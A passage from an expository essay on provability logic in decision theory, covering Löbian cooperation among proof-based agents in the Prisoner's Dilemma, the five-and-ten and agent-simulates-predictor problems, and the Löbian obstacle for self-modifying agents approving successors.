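p ↔ □p ∧ □¬□⊥.

The second box means that PA proves the copy defects against DefectBot. By the formalized version of Gödel's second theorem, □¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥. Since □⊥ implies □p, the right-hand side reduces to □⊥, which is false. The two copies defect against each other and get 1 each.

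With PA+1 in the second check, the equation becomes

p ↔ □p ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬□⊥).

The second box now contains a tautology, so p is equivalent to □p, and Löb's theorem gives a proof of p. The copies cooperate and get 2 each. The rank table shows the same difference.

| Rank | PA-only version against its copy | PrudentBot against its copy | PrudentBot against FairBot | PrudentBot against CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
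| 0 | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| 1 | defects | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| 2 and above | defects | cooperates | cooperates | defects |

Against CooperateBot, PrudentBot's second check succeeds only if PA+1 is inconsistent, as it is at ranks 0 and 1. PrudentBot's settled value is therefore "defects", and it gets 3.

### More partners, and fewer

Barasz and colleagues remark that PrudentBot's second check could use PA+n for a much larger n. PrudentBot would then cooperate with more players and be no less safe.

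If PrudentBot's second check used PA+2, it would gain cooperation with a FairBot that searches the proofs of PA+1 instead of PA. This FairBot cooperates with DefectBot exactly when PA+1 is inconsistent, so proving that it defects against DefectBot requires PA+2. The ordinary PrudentBot doesn't find that proof, and both players defect. With the stronger check, PrudentBot finds it, and by Löb's theorem both cooperate.

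Raising n doesn't expose PrudentBot to defectors, because it still needs a PA proof that the opponent cooperates with it. If the added axioms are true, PrudentBot still defects against every player that cooperates with DefectBot.

The same example shows that a stronger theory can leave an agent worse off. The FairBot that searches PA cooperates with PrudentBot and gets 2. The FairBot that searches PA+1, which adds a true axiom to PA, gets only 1 against the same opponent because it is harder for other agents to prove things about its behaviour.

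Some opponents require a strong theory. For each number K, Barasz and colleagues define a WaitFairBot that cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates. Since PA+K is consistent, WaitFairBot acts like a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+K. But PA+K can't prove that WaitFairBot ever cooperates, because that would prove PA+K consistent. A FairBot that searches PA+(K+1) therefore reaches mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot, while one that searches PA+K or anything weaker does not. Any given proof-searching player that defects against DefectBot will fail to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot if K is large enough, even though WaitFairBot always cooperates with CooperateBot.

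No player does best against every opponent. TrollBot, another example from Barasz and colleagues, cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot, so CooperateBot does better against it than PrudentBot does. Barasz and colleagues don't expect to meet TrollBots outside such constructions, but they know of no natural definition of "best player" that deals with them. They also say their theorems don't yet show that intelligent agents would cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, since real agents rarely have perfectly reliable access to each other's source code.

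### Players with limited time

A real program has to limit its search. Let FairBot_k be a version that searches only proofs of up to k characters, and let □_k φ mean that PA proves φ in at most k characters. Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for this setting in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Roughly, let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f be a computable function that grows sufficiently faster than the logarithm of k. If PA proves

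for all k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k),

then there is some threshold above which PA proves p(k) for all k.

The proof adapts the usual argument for Löb's theorem to account for the length of each proof. Substituting a particular k into a proof about all k adds only about log k characters. When PA verifies a proof, the verification is longer than the original proof, but Critch estimates that it is longer by at most a constant factor in a proof system designed for easy checking. If f grows fast enough to cover both increases, all the proofs in the argument fit within their length limits once k is large enough.

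Taking p(k) to be "FairBot_k cooperates with its copy" shows that the two copies cooperate for every sufficiently large k. Critch had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the copies would do, and all of them first gave a wrong answer or an invalid argument. Most expected the searches to reach their limits without finding a proof. A more general theorem covers two different players with different limits, provided each cooperates when it finds a suitable proof and allows longer proofs for opponents with longer source code.

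In the bounded setting, PA+1 helps PrudentBot by shortening a proof rather than making it possible, as it does in the unbounded setting. FairBot_k's search is finite, so PA can prove that FairBot_k defects against DefectBot by writing the whole search out. But this amounts to proving that PA has no contradiction within about k characters, which by Pudlák's results takes a long proof in PA and a short one in PA+1. Oesterheld notes that the details of the proof search matter more for PrudentBot than for FairBot, and that some questions about them are open.

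Oesterheld also shows that players built on different principles cooperate with each other. One cooperates if PA proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", which has the same form as the rule of the agent with the button. Another uses no proofs and cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the opponent's program and copies its move. This player sometimes cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot has to accept a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with high probability. If the required probability is at most 1 − ε, the two cooperate.

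### Two problems that no modal decision theory can both solve

Although a little extra strength in the right place was enough in these games, no amount is enough with some predictors. For example, an agent might have two actions, a and b, and face two possible universes. In the first, it gets a prize exactly when PA proves that it takes a. In the second, it gets the prize exactly when PA proves that it takes b. An agent can win in either universe alone by always taking the rewarded action, but no modal decision theory wins in both.

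The rank table gives a short proof. PA proves "the agent takes a" only if the sentence is true at every rank, including rank 0. So the agent must take a at rank 0 to win in the first universe and b at rank 0 to win in the second. But in a modal decision theory, every letter for an outcome appears inside a box, and every box is true at rank 0 in both universes. The agent therefore takes the same action at rank 0 in both universes and loses in at least one.

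An agent that searches PA+n is still a modal decision theory, so a larger n doesn't help.

A commenter on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* suggested strengthening the predictor instead. Suppose there are N actions and, for each action, a universe that rewards the agent if PA+M proves that the agent takes it. The commenter thought that some decision theory would win in all N universes exactly when M is at least N − 1. With two actions, a predictor using PA+1 would then be enough.

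This is too optimistic for modal decision theories. A predictor that uses PA+M ignores the ranks below M, so the agent only has to take the rewarded action from rank M on. But the predictor's search succeeds automatically at every rank up to M, so at those ranks the agent gets the prize in all N universes. The agent's action at rank M depends only on the outcomes at lower ranks. Those are the same in every universe, so the agent takes the same action at rank M in all of them and can win in only one, however large M is.

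A program that reads the definition of its universe and looks up the rewarded action would win every time. The impossibility applies to agents whose only information about their universe is what some theory proves about its outcomes.

### An agent that shuns the best action

Benja Fallenstein's variant of the "five-and-ten" problem needs only one universe. Action 2 always yields 5. Action 1 yields 10, unless PA proves that the agent does not take it, in which case it yields 0. If PA is sound, no agent takes an action that PA proves it doesn't take, so any agent that takes action 1 gets 10.

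Modal UDT with PA nevertheless takes action 2.

| Rank | PA agent takes | Because of the sentence | Payoff | PA+1 agent takes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 leads to 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 leads to 10 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 and above | 2 | 2 leads to 5 | 5 | 1 | 10 |

The PA agent takes action 1 only at rank 0, where PA proves everything, including that the agent doesn't take action 1. The payoff there is therefore 0. So PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0", and the agent gets only 5.

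Fallenstein found this more troubling than the earlier problem, in which action 1 is good exactly when PA is consistent. In that problem, PA proves nothing about where action 1 leads, so anyone looking at the available proofs can see that the agent lacks information. Here, PA proves exactly one payoff for each action, 0 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, so the agent's choice is correct as judged by these proofs.

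Fallenstein wrote that modal UDT still fails here with a proof system stronger than PA, but also that the proof covers only PA. The rank table settles the question by showing that the PA+1 agent gets 10 at rank 1. The agent ignores rank 0, so it takes action 1 again at rank 1. It gets 10 because it took action 1 at rank 0, so PA can't prove that it doesn't take action 1. From then on, the agent has a proof that action 1 leads to 10.

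There is still a separate problem for each theory. If action 1 yields 0 when PA+n proves that the agent doesn't take it, an agent that searches PA+n gets 5 for the same reason as before, and one that searches PA+(n+1) gets 10. The designer therefore has to give the agent a theory one level stronger than the predictor's.

### When PA+100 fails to predict an agent

In ordinary modal UDT, a later search can't use the fact that the earlier ones failed, since proving that a search failed requires the consistency of the theory searched. *Escalating* modal UDT avoids this by using PA+1 for its first search, PA+2 for its second, and so on. With two actions and three payoffs, the agent makes at most six searches, so a predictor that uses PA+100 seems more than strong enough to predict it.

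Patrick LaVictoire conjectured that, in simple problems with such a predictor, the prediction would be right and the agent would choose the best action given a correct prediction. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* refutes both parts with two problems. In each, the agent chooses between α and β, and β always pays 5. They differ in what α pays:

- In the first problem, α pays 10 if PA+100 proves that the agent takes β, and 0 otherwise.
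- In the second problem, α pays 0 if PA+100 proves that the agent takes β, and 10 otherwise.

The agent searches for proofs of "α leads to 10", "β leads to 10", "α leads to 5" and "β leads to 5", in that order.

| Rank | First problem: action and payoff | Second problem: action and payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | α, 10 | α, 0 |
| 2 | α, 10 | β, 5 |
| 3 | α, 10 | α, 0 |
| 4 to 100 | α, 10 | β, 5 |
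| 101 | α, 0 | β, 5 |
| 102 and above | β, 5 | β, 5 |

In the first problem, the agent actually takes β. It finds no proof that α leads to 10, because it would then take α, and PA+100 would have proved a falsehood. The agent's other searches for an outcome better than "β leads to 5" also fail. But PA+100 can't prove that the agent takes β. At ranks up to 100, the predictor's search succeeds automatically, so α pays 10 and the agent takes it. The agent switches to β only at rank 102. PA+102 would predict the agent's choice correctly, but replacing PA+100 with PA+102 in the problem would delay the switch by two ranks.

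The agent makes the right choice here, since α would have yielded 0. In the second problem, PA+100 correctly predicts that the agent takes β, and the agent gets 5, while an agent that always takes α gets 10. The escalating agent misses the 10 because its first search would have to establish that PA+100 is consistent, which PA+1 can't prove.

The second problem is the five-and-ten variant with PA+100 in place of PA. A version of modal UDT that uses PA+101 from its first search would therefore get 10. Escalation strengthens the axioms only after a search has failed, and by then the agent is considering worse payoffs.

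*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* suggests that a predictor that never fails could use PA together with all true Π1 sentences. When one of the agent's searches finds nothing, that fact is a true Π1 sentence. This theory therefore always determines the agent's action, but no program can list its axioms.

### The agent that simulates its predictor

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box that holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Agents predicted to take only the closed box end up much richer than those predicted to take both.

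In April 2010 Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem called "agent simulates predictor". *Example decision theory problem* introduced it to a wider audience. The agent has enough computing power to run the predictor's entire computation and find out what is in the closed box. It then has no reason to leave $1,000 behind, so it takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this by general reasoning, without running the agent, so it leaves the closed box empty. Drescher credits Wei Dai and others with earlier examples of the same difficulty in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

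*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives two formal versions of Newcomb's problem. One party searches for proofs in PA without limit, and the other searches for proofs up to some large length N in ZFC, which proves that PA is sound. The predictor fills the closed box only if it finds a proof that the agent takes one box before finding any proof that the agent takes both. The agent searches for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the action named in the first proof it finds.

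| Agent searches | Predictor searches | Agent takes | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC proofs up to length N | all PA proofs | one box | $1,000,000 |
| all PA proofs | ZFC proofs up to length N | both boxes | $1,000 |

In the first version, the agent's computation is finite, so PA can prove what the agent does by tracing each step. ZFC has a short proof of this and also proves that PA is sound. ZFC therefore proves that the agent takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does. The agent can then prove that taking one box leads to $1,000,000. It can't prove that any action leads to $1,001,000, because that would require the predictor to be wrong, so it takes one box.

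Con(PA) is enough for this, so the agent doesn't need all of ZFC. PA proves whatever the agent actually does, and if PA is consistent, it doesn't also prove the opposite.

In the second version, the predictor's computation is the finite one, so PA can prove how it runs and what is in the closed box. If the box is full, PA proves that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000, and the agent takes both. If the box is empty, PA proves that taking both leads to $1,000 and proves no higher payoff for either action, so the agent again takes both. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes both boxes in either case, and the predictor finds this proof and leaves the closed box empty.

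The agent that loses has the weaker axioms and the longer search, so it doesn't lose because its theory is too strong. Stronger axioms wouldn't help it either. Even if it searched all the proofs of a sound theory much stronger than ZFC, it could still trace the predictor's computation, and it would take both boxes if the box were full. A sound predictor can therefore never prove that this agent takes one box, so it never fills the box.

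*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* recounts a game of Slepnev's in which extra strength hurts the agent in a similar way. A human and an agent that can fully simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. Once the agent has worked out the human's number, it does best by writing 10 minus that number. A human who knows this can write 9 and leave the agent with 1.

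### Proposed replies

Some readers of *Example decision theory problem* thought Drescher's problem contradicts itself, because the predictor foresees the agent's choice while the agent treats the prediction as independent of that choice. The formal version shows that both can be true. Another reader objected that the problem didn't specify what happens if the predictor finds no proof. In the formal version, the box stays empty in that case.

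A further objection is that the predictor has an unfair advantage, since its theory proves the agent's theory consistent but not vice versa. The designer can't remove this asymmetry by adding an axiom to the agent's theory, because if two theories of this kind each prove the other consistent, each can prove its own consistency, so both are inconsistent.

One could also argue that the losing agent is right to take both boxes. A comment on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* points out that the agent's theory doesn't prove that the predictor's theory is consistent, so the agent has no guarantee that the prediction will match its choice. The commenter still found it worrying that the agent proves "taking one box leads to $0" and doesn't prove "taking one box leads to $1,000,000". As in the five-and-ten variant, the agent rejects the action it ought to take because of something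 it has proved about that action.

Another reply is that the agent should stop reasoning sooner. A comment on *Predictable Exploration* describes a predictor that searches PA+1 for a limited time and fills the box if it finds a proof that the agent takes one box. The agent uses PA and has far more time. If the agent stopped early, it could reason that a short computation ending in one-boxing has a short proof, which the predictor will find. It would then take one box and get $1,000,000 without needing to know that PA+1 is sound.

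Deciding when to stop is difficult because the agent benefits from thinking longer in other problems. It would have to stop early enough for the predictor to prove what it does. It would also have to search long enough to check that PA+1 yields no false prediction within the predictor's time limit, or it couldn't rule out getting the money from both boxes. The commenter thinks the bounded version of Löb's theorem makes it very unlikely that any length of search meets both conditions.

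abramdemski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, replaces proofs with a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and improves them the longer it runs. The agent runs the inductor briefly and uses the result to choose a policy, meaning a rule for turning later, better beliefs into an action. It then runs the inductor for much longer and applies the policy. If the agent chooses its policy early enough, the predictor can work out which one it chose. The agent therefore does best with a policy of taking one box. Stronger axioms also matter less in this setting, because an inductor that runs long enough learns to trust the predictions of stronger theories.

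abramdemski calls this a dirty trick, since nothing in the method determines how early is early enough. It also seems to fail on a problem called Troll Bridge. The agent gets 5 for staying on its side of a bridge and 10 for crossing, but a troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses as one of its occasional random experiments, and then it gets 0. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to 0. It would then cross only as an experiment, so crossing would indeed lead to 0. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing leads to 0, and it stays where it is. abramdemski had not checked this argument in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it.

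In the later discussion, Richard Ngo suggested adding more stages, with an even shorter run of the inductor deciding how the next one should choose the policy. Martín Soto replied that this only moves the trade-off, because the earliest stage still needs enough information for a sensible choice, without the information the agent would be better off ignoring. Soto argued that no method can guarantee both in general, because an agent can know which facts to leave out only if it has already thought about them or was lucky in its starting assumptions.

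## The Löbian obstacle: each approved successor trusts less

An agent that can edit its own code, or create another agent to take over its work, has to decide whether this successor will act well. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper on tiling agents models this decision for agents that act on proofs.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky's post introducing the paper, explains why such agents would want proofs rather than test results. Testing leaves some chance of a disastrous error in each rewrite, and the risk accumulates. If each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a thousand rewrites is about 63%. Proofs add no such risk with each rewrite, provided the axioms are true.

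### The step that needs trust

An agent in the model takes an action b only if its theory proves the sentence safe(b), which stands for "if the agent takes b, then either b achieves the goal or nothing important happens". If it finds no such proof, it does nothing, which is assumed to be harmless in the model.

Building a successor is one more action, so the parent needs a proof that building it is safe. Let U be the parent's theory and V the successor's, and suppose the successor follows the same rule. The parent would like to argue in U as follows, for every action b:

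1. If the successor takes b, then V proves safe(b).
2. **If V proves safe(b), then safe(b) is true.**
3. So if the successor takes b, then either b achieves the goal or nothing important happens.
4. If the successor takes no action, nothing important happens.
5. So building the successor is safe.

The parent can verify steps 1 and 4 by reading the successor's code. Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, and step 5 from steps 3 and 4. Only step 2 requires the parent to trust V. If the successor has a fixed, finite list of actions, local reflection for V is enough. If the parent has to cover an unlimited range of actions in one argument, it needs uniform reflection. A weaker assumption, Con(V), is enough when safe(b) is a Π1 sentence, such as "the lamp never breaks".

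Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, arrive at the same step with a different design. An untrusted program, the suggester, proposes an action together with a proof that its expected utility is at least that of a default action. The agent takes the proposed action if a verifier accepts the proof, and otherwise takes the default. People who believe the theorems of the verifier's theory can trust this agent without knowing anything about the suggester. For the agent to approve a successor of the same design, it has to assume that its action installs the successor and that the new default is at least as good as the old one. It also has to make one assumption about logic, that whatever the verifier accepts as proved is true.

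### Why parent and successor cannot share a theory

The obvious choice for V is the parent's own theory, U. Step 2 then becomes "if U proves safe(b), then safe(b)", and by Löb's theorem U can prove this only if it proves safe(b). Since the argument must cover every action, U would have to prove that every action is safe, including any that would prevent the goal from being achieved. The successor also reasons in U, so its rule would permit every action.

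Fallenstein and Soares find the same absurdity in their design, where U would have to prove that every action is at least as good as the successor's default. This would make the default policy the worst possible.

A sensible theory doesn't prove this, so the parent can't take step 2 and won't build even an exact copy of itself. This is the Löbian obstacle. Anyone who trusts the parent has the same reasons to trust the copy, but the parent can't use those reasons.

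Fallenstein and Soares argue that the obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites its own code once it proves that the rewrite is better than carrying on unchanged. The machine can't show that a new version using the same theory is reliable. It also has trouble showing that any rewrite is strictly better, because it can't prove that its theory is consistent. If the theory is inconsistent, the unchanged machine might later accept a proof for any action, and that action might be the best one.

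An agent has the same difficulty with programs it didn't build. In *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, Fallenstein imagines an AI that reasons in PA and comes across an automatic theorem prover that also uses PA and displays a lemma the AI needs. The AI can establish that PA proves the lemma, but it can't conclude that the lemma is true.

If the screen showed the whole proof, the AI could use the lemma. As *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025) notes, for any given number m and formula φ, PA proves "if m codes a proof of φ, then φ". If m codes such a proof, PA proves φ, and if it doesn't, PA can verify that by calculation. But PA generally can't prove "if *some* number codes a proof of φ, then φ".

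### What reflection buys

The parent can take step 2 if its theory includes reflection for V. In the hierarchy built from a base theory T by adding uniform reflection, this gives a simple rule: **an agent that reasons in RFN^α(T) can use the five-step argument to approve a successor that reasons in RFN^β(T) exactly when β is smaller than α.** (The tiling-agents paper writes these theories as T+α and T+β.)

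If β is smaller than α, one of the rounds that produced RFN^α(T) added uniform reflection for RFN^β(T), so the parent has step 2 as an axiom. If β is at least α, RFN^β(T) contains the parent's theory, so a parent that could prove reflection for RFN^β(T) would also prove its own theory consistent. Gödel's second theorem rules this out if the parent's theory is consistent. The rule assumes a system of ordinal codes, such as the standard one below ε₀, that lets the parent verify which theories contain which.

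Fallenstein and Soares give an example that starts from the set theory ZFC. An agent whose theory is seven rounds of reflection above ZFC can approve a successor six rounds above ZFC, which can approve one five rounds above, and so on. The agent can therefore rewrite itself only seven times in this way. Fallenstein and Soares do not find this solution particularly satisfactory.

An infinite starting ordinal allows longer chains. The next table shows a chain that starts at ω+2, where each agent gives up as little trust as it can.

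| Agent's level | Levels it can approve | Level it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| ω+2 | ω+1 and below | ω+1 |
| ω+1 | ω and below | ω |
| ω | any finite level | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 999 and below | 999 |
| … | … | … |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | none | none |

At level ω, the agent has to choose a specific n to use reflection. Its theory includes reflection for RFN^n(T) for each particular n, but it can't prove "for every n, whatever RFN^n(T) proves is true". As with PA+ω and consistency, the general statement would amount to reflection for the agent's own theory.

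Once the agent at ω names 1,000, at most 1,001 agents can follow, at levels 1,000 down to 0. It could have named a far larger number, but it has to choose one before it knows how many rewrites will be needed. An agent at ω+1 can leave the number open because it trusts its successor at ω to choose it.

Higher ordinals allow more of these choices. An agent at ω·2 can pick any level ω+m, which fixes how many steps remain before the chain reaches ω, where another agent will choose a number. An agent at ω² can pick any level ω·k+m, which fixes how many more times an agent will choose. But every strictly decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite, which is also why Goodstein sequences end. So a chain that starts at an infinite level, whether ω+2, ε₀ or Γ₀, can be as long as the agents like, but it must stop.

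Fallenstein uses a parable to explain why trust has to decrease at each step. A young mathematician believes a surprising theorem because her thesis advisor, who reasons exactly as she does, has proved it. The advisor's proof is that her own advisor proved it, and so on through an infinite past. Each of them has checked that the previous one reasons correctly, but nobody has proved the theorem directly. If a theory could prove that everything it proves is true, this kind of reasoning would let it prove any statement. If each mathematician can trust only someone with a weaker theory, the chain has to end with someone who proved the theorem directly.

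The quantity that runs out can be the number of layers of proof instead of the strength of the theory. Nik Weaver suggested that an agent could also act on a proof that a proof exists, a proof that such a proof exists, and so on for any number of layers. Fallenstein points out that the AI could then use the lemma on the prover's screen if the screen also showed the number of layers. Knowing only that there is *some* number wouldn't be enough, just as the agent at ω can't approve a successor if it knows only that the successor's level is finite.

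### What each step costs

A successor at a lower level proves fewer theorems, so it may act differently from its parent. For example, the lamp's safety device might search the successor's theory V for a contradiction. The parent can prove that V is consistent, so it presses the button. If the parent leaves the decision to the successor, the lamp stays off because the successor can't prove that V is consistent.

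The successor also can't prove that certain programs always halt. One such program takes an input n, searches all V-proofs of up to n symbols, and lists every program they prove halts on every input. It then runs each listed program on n and outputs one more than the largest result. With uniform reflection for V, the parent can prove that this program always halts. V can't prove this for any program that computes the same function. If it could, that program would be on the list for every large enough n, and its output on n would have to be larger than itself.

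The parent can reduce the loss by passing on theorems it has proved. If it has proved φ, it can build a successor that reasons in V+φ. Whenever V+φ proves a claim, V proves that φ implies the claim. The parent trusts V and has proved φ, so it can accept the claim. But no single sentence consistent with V implies every instance of reflection for V, so the successor still can't prove everything its parent can.

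How much this matters depends on what the designer wants. An agent that starts at level 10^100 will never run out of rewrites in practice, and near the top of the hierarchy the missing theorems may not affect any decision it faces. But theories can only get weaker along such a chain, so a later agent that finds good reasons to adopt an axiom beyond its theory can't use the five steps to approve a successor that has it.

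### Could the parent predict or recheck its successor?

The parent needs step 2 only because it doesn't know what the successor will do or which proof it will find. If the parent could work out which action the successor will take, it could try to prove directly that the action is safe.

MIRI's *New report*, which announces a later paper by Fallenstein and Soares, explains why they rule this out. A parent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor, so a less intelligent parent has to reason about those actions in general terms. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Vingean principle.

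The principle is convincing for a successor that is much more capable, but less so for minor repairs. Suppose an agent wants to replace a slow sorting routine with a faster one, and can prove that both always give the same output. If the change leaves its decisions the same, the agent can prove that the new version is exactly as good as the old one without trusting any unseen proofs. That is enough for a rule like Fallenstein and Soares's, which compares an action with a default, if the default is to stay unchanged, but not for Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's, which requires a proof that the action is safe outright. If the faster routine lets the agent find more proofs before its time runs out, its decisions will change, and it needs step 2 again.

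Alternatively, the successor could show the parent each proof before acting on it. This avoids the obstacle because the parent can rely on any proof it has checked. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, describes a modern version for programs that modify themselves. An untrusted proposer, such as a language model, submits a change with a proof that it meets a set standard, and a small trusted checker accepts or rejects it. In one of Amin's examples, the program is an interpreter, and a change may add new behaviour but must preserve the old. The checker accepted a change that makes "(2 3 4)", which previously had no meaning, mean 2 × 3 × 4. It refuses a change that would double every numerical result, because there is no proof that this preserves the old behaviour.

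Rechecking proofs is slow. Harrison (1995), in *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving*, notes that theorem provers can check every proof step by step, but that some researchers believe this will never be efficient enough for large, complex proofs and propose using reflection to justify shortcuts. A comment on *Naturalistic trust among AIs* suggests that agents usually accept each other's claims and only occasionally demand a full proof. An agent that accepted a claim this way before an irreversible action would still be acting on a proof it hadn't seen.

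The other drawback is that the successor never fully replaces its parent, because the parent's checker has to stay in place and approve everything the successor does. Replacing the checker brings back the original question of whether to trust the new one. In Amin's interpreter, a change to the checker at one level has to pass the checker at the level above.

A related program, *climber*, lets the theory itself grow. It accepts a new axiom scheme only if the proof assistant Lean has checked a proof that the scheme is sound. In its main example, a small propositional theory gains a reflection scheme and can then prove a formula expressing the original theory's consistency, which it couldn't prove before. So a theory can become stronger over time if an even stronger system verifies each addition. Lean's logic stays fixed, and *climber* covers only one round of reflection.

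### Could the designer forbid changes to the logic?

If rewriting the proof system causes the trouble, the designer could prevent the machine from changing that part of its code. Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) mentions restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. A reader of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* proposed an AI that can change only its database of beliefs, while its methods of thinking and deciding stay fixed.

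The obstacle arises even when the logic doesn't change, because the parent can't approve an exact copy of itself. Fallenstein and Soares treat leaving the code alone as an action that puts an identical agent in charge of the next decision. If the goal depends on that decision, the agent has to reason about whether its later self will choose well. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post similarly pointed out that an agent that gathers information because it expects to make better decisions later is already relying on its future reasoning.

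The designer can get around this in particular cases by writing a permission into the agent. For example, the agent might be free to replace its suggester without a proof, because the verifier will still check every suggestion. The designer's trust in the theory then takes the place of step 2. But this works only for kinds of change the designer anticipated.

### Could the agent trust its logic without proving it sound?

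*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that an agent acting on proofs in a logic L must already believe, outside L, that L is sound, because otherwise it would have no reason to act on them. The same belief should cover L-proofs from any source, including a successor.

This works if the successor uses only L. But a parent that acts on its belief about L is in effect reasoning in a stronger theory, L plus reflection for L. A successor that also acts on this belief uses the stronger theory too, which the parent's belief doesn't cover. The parent can therefore approve only a successor one level down, as in the hierarchy.

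One could instead weaken the assumptions behind Löb's theorem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) looks for logics of belief in which the theorem's proof fails. It argues that such logics should still allow self-referring sentences, because humans can reason about them and any advanced artificial agent will be able to as well. The remaining assumptions to weaken are the rules for the box, such as the principle that whatever is provable is provably provable. A designer can drop one of these rules if the box stands for some kind of belief, but not if it stands for provability in a theory that contains PA, because there the rules are all theorems.

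Some researchers have stopped requiring proofs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that maximise expected utility. It cites Stuart Armstrong's observation that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities.

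## Endless chains of trust and the goals they can serve

The chains in the last section end because each step lowers an ordinal. But a parent needs only a proof that its successor's theory is reliable in order to approve it, so there might be an infinite sequence of theories T_0, T_1, T_2, … in which each proves that the next is reliable. Gödel's second theorem rules out a loop of theories that each prove the next consistent, but not a sequence that never returns to an earlier theory.

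### Waterfalls

The obvious way to build an endless chain of trust, letting each T_n be PA plus uniform reflection for T_(n+1), makes every theory in the chain inconsistent. This defines each theory in terms of a later one, but the diagonal lemma shows that sequences fitting the definition exist. One of them consists entirely of inconsistent theories, because if T_(n+1) proves 0 = 1, then PA can verify this, and reflection for T_(n+1) yields 0 = 1 in T_n. Stiennon's *Recursively-Defined Logical Theories Are Well-Defined* gives a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that any two sequences fitting the definition have the same theorems, which rules out a consistent one.

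Marcello Herreshoff avoided this by attaching a condition to each axiom. Let ψ(n) be the sentence "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC". In Herreshoff's "waterfall", T_n is PA together with the following axiom for every formula φ(x):

ψ(n) → ∀x (□_T_(n+1) φ(x) → φ(x)).

If ZFC is consistent, PA can prove ψ(n) for each particular n by checking that number, so T_n proves full uniform reflection for T_(n+1). But PA cannot prove that ψ(n) holds for every n, since that would prove ZFC consistent. PA therefore cannot rule out that some n codes a contradiction in ZFC, in which case T_n would be plain PA and T_0 would be only n rounds of reflection above it.

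Visser (1988), in *A descending hierarchy of reflection principles*, had already built a similar sequence. Visser's T_n is PA plus uniform reflection for T_(n+1) if no number up to n codes a contradiction in ZF (which is ZFC without the axiom of choice), and plain PA otherwise. Łełyk and Walsh give a version of the consistency proof, which runs as follows:

1. Work in ZF and suppose that ZF is inconsistent. Let n be the smallest code of a contradiction. Then T_n is PA, and T_0 is PA with n rounds of uniform reflection. ZF proves that this theory is consistent.
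2. So ZF proves "if ZF is inconsistent, T_0 is consistent", or equivalently, "if T_0 is inconsistent, ZF is consistent".
3. Now suppose that T_0 really is inconsistent. ZF can verify the contradiction, so by step 2 it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, ZF is then inconsistent.
4. So if ZF is consistent, T_0 is too. T_0 proves Con(T_1), and a consistent theory proves no false Π1 sentence, so T_1 is also consistent. The same argument continues down the sequence.

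Visser contrasts such descending sequences with the ascending hierarchies of Turing and Feferman, which grow as one keeps reflecting on what one already accepts. Descending sequences "rest on presumption". T_0 contains all the later theories from the start, because it can verify any proof in T_1 and apply reflection to the conclusion, and so on down the sequence. The agents in an endless chain therefore still lose theorems at every step, but they never run out of successors.

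### The button that no agent presses

Although the theories in a waterfall are consistent, they prove false sentences about the natural numbers. A decision problem called the procrastination paradox shows why. An endless series of agents takes turns, one per day. They want one of them to press a button, but don't care when. The agent on day n reasons in T_n and presses the button unless it can prove that a later agent will.

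On day n, the agent can argue in T_n that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or find a T_(n+1)-proof that someone later will. By reflection for T_(n+1), the conclusion of such a proof is true. Either way, a later agent presses the button, so today's agent doesn't press it. Every agent can make this argument, so none presses the button.

T_n therefore proves "an agent after day n presses the button", which is false. "The agent on day m presses" means that T_m has no proof of a certain kind, which is a Π1 claim, so the sentence T_n proves is Σ2. The argument requires only that a computer can list the theories and that each theory proves the next theory's reflection principle for Σ2 sentences. So in every computable sequence of this kind, including every one with full uniform reflection, each theory proves a false Σ2 sentence.

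The natural numbers are therefore not a model of any of these theories. Every consistent theory has a model, so the theories in a waterfall do have models, but only *nonstandard* ones, in which extra "infinite" numbers come after all the ordinary ones. In such a model an agent does press the button, but on a day whose number is infinite.

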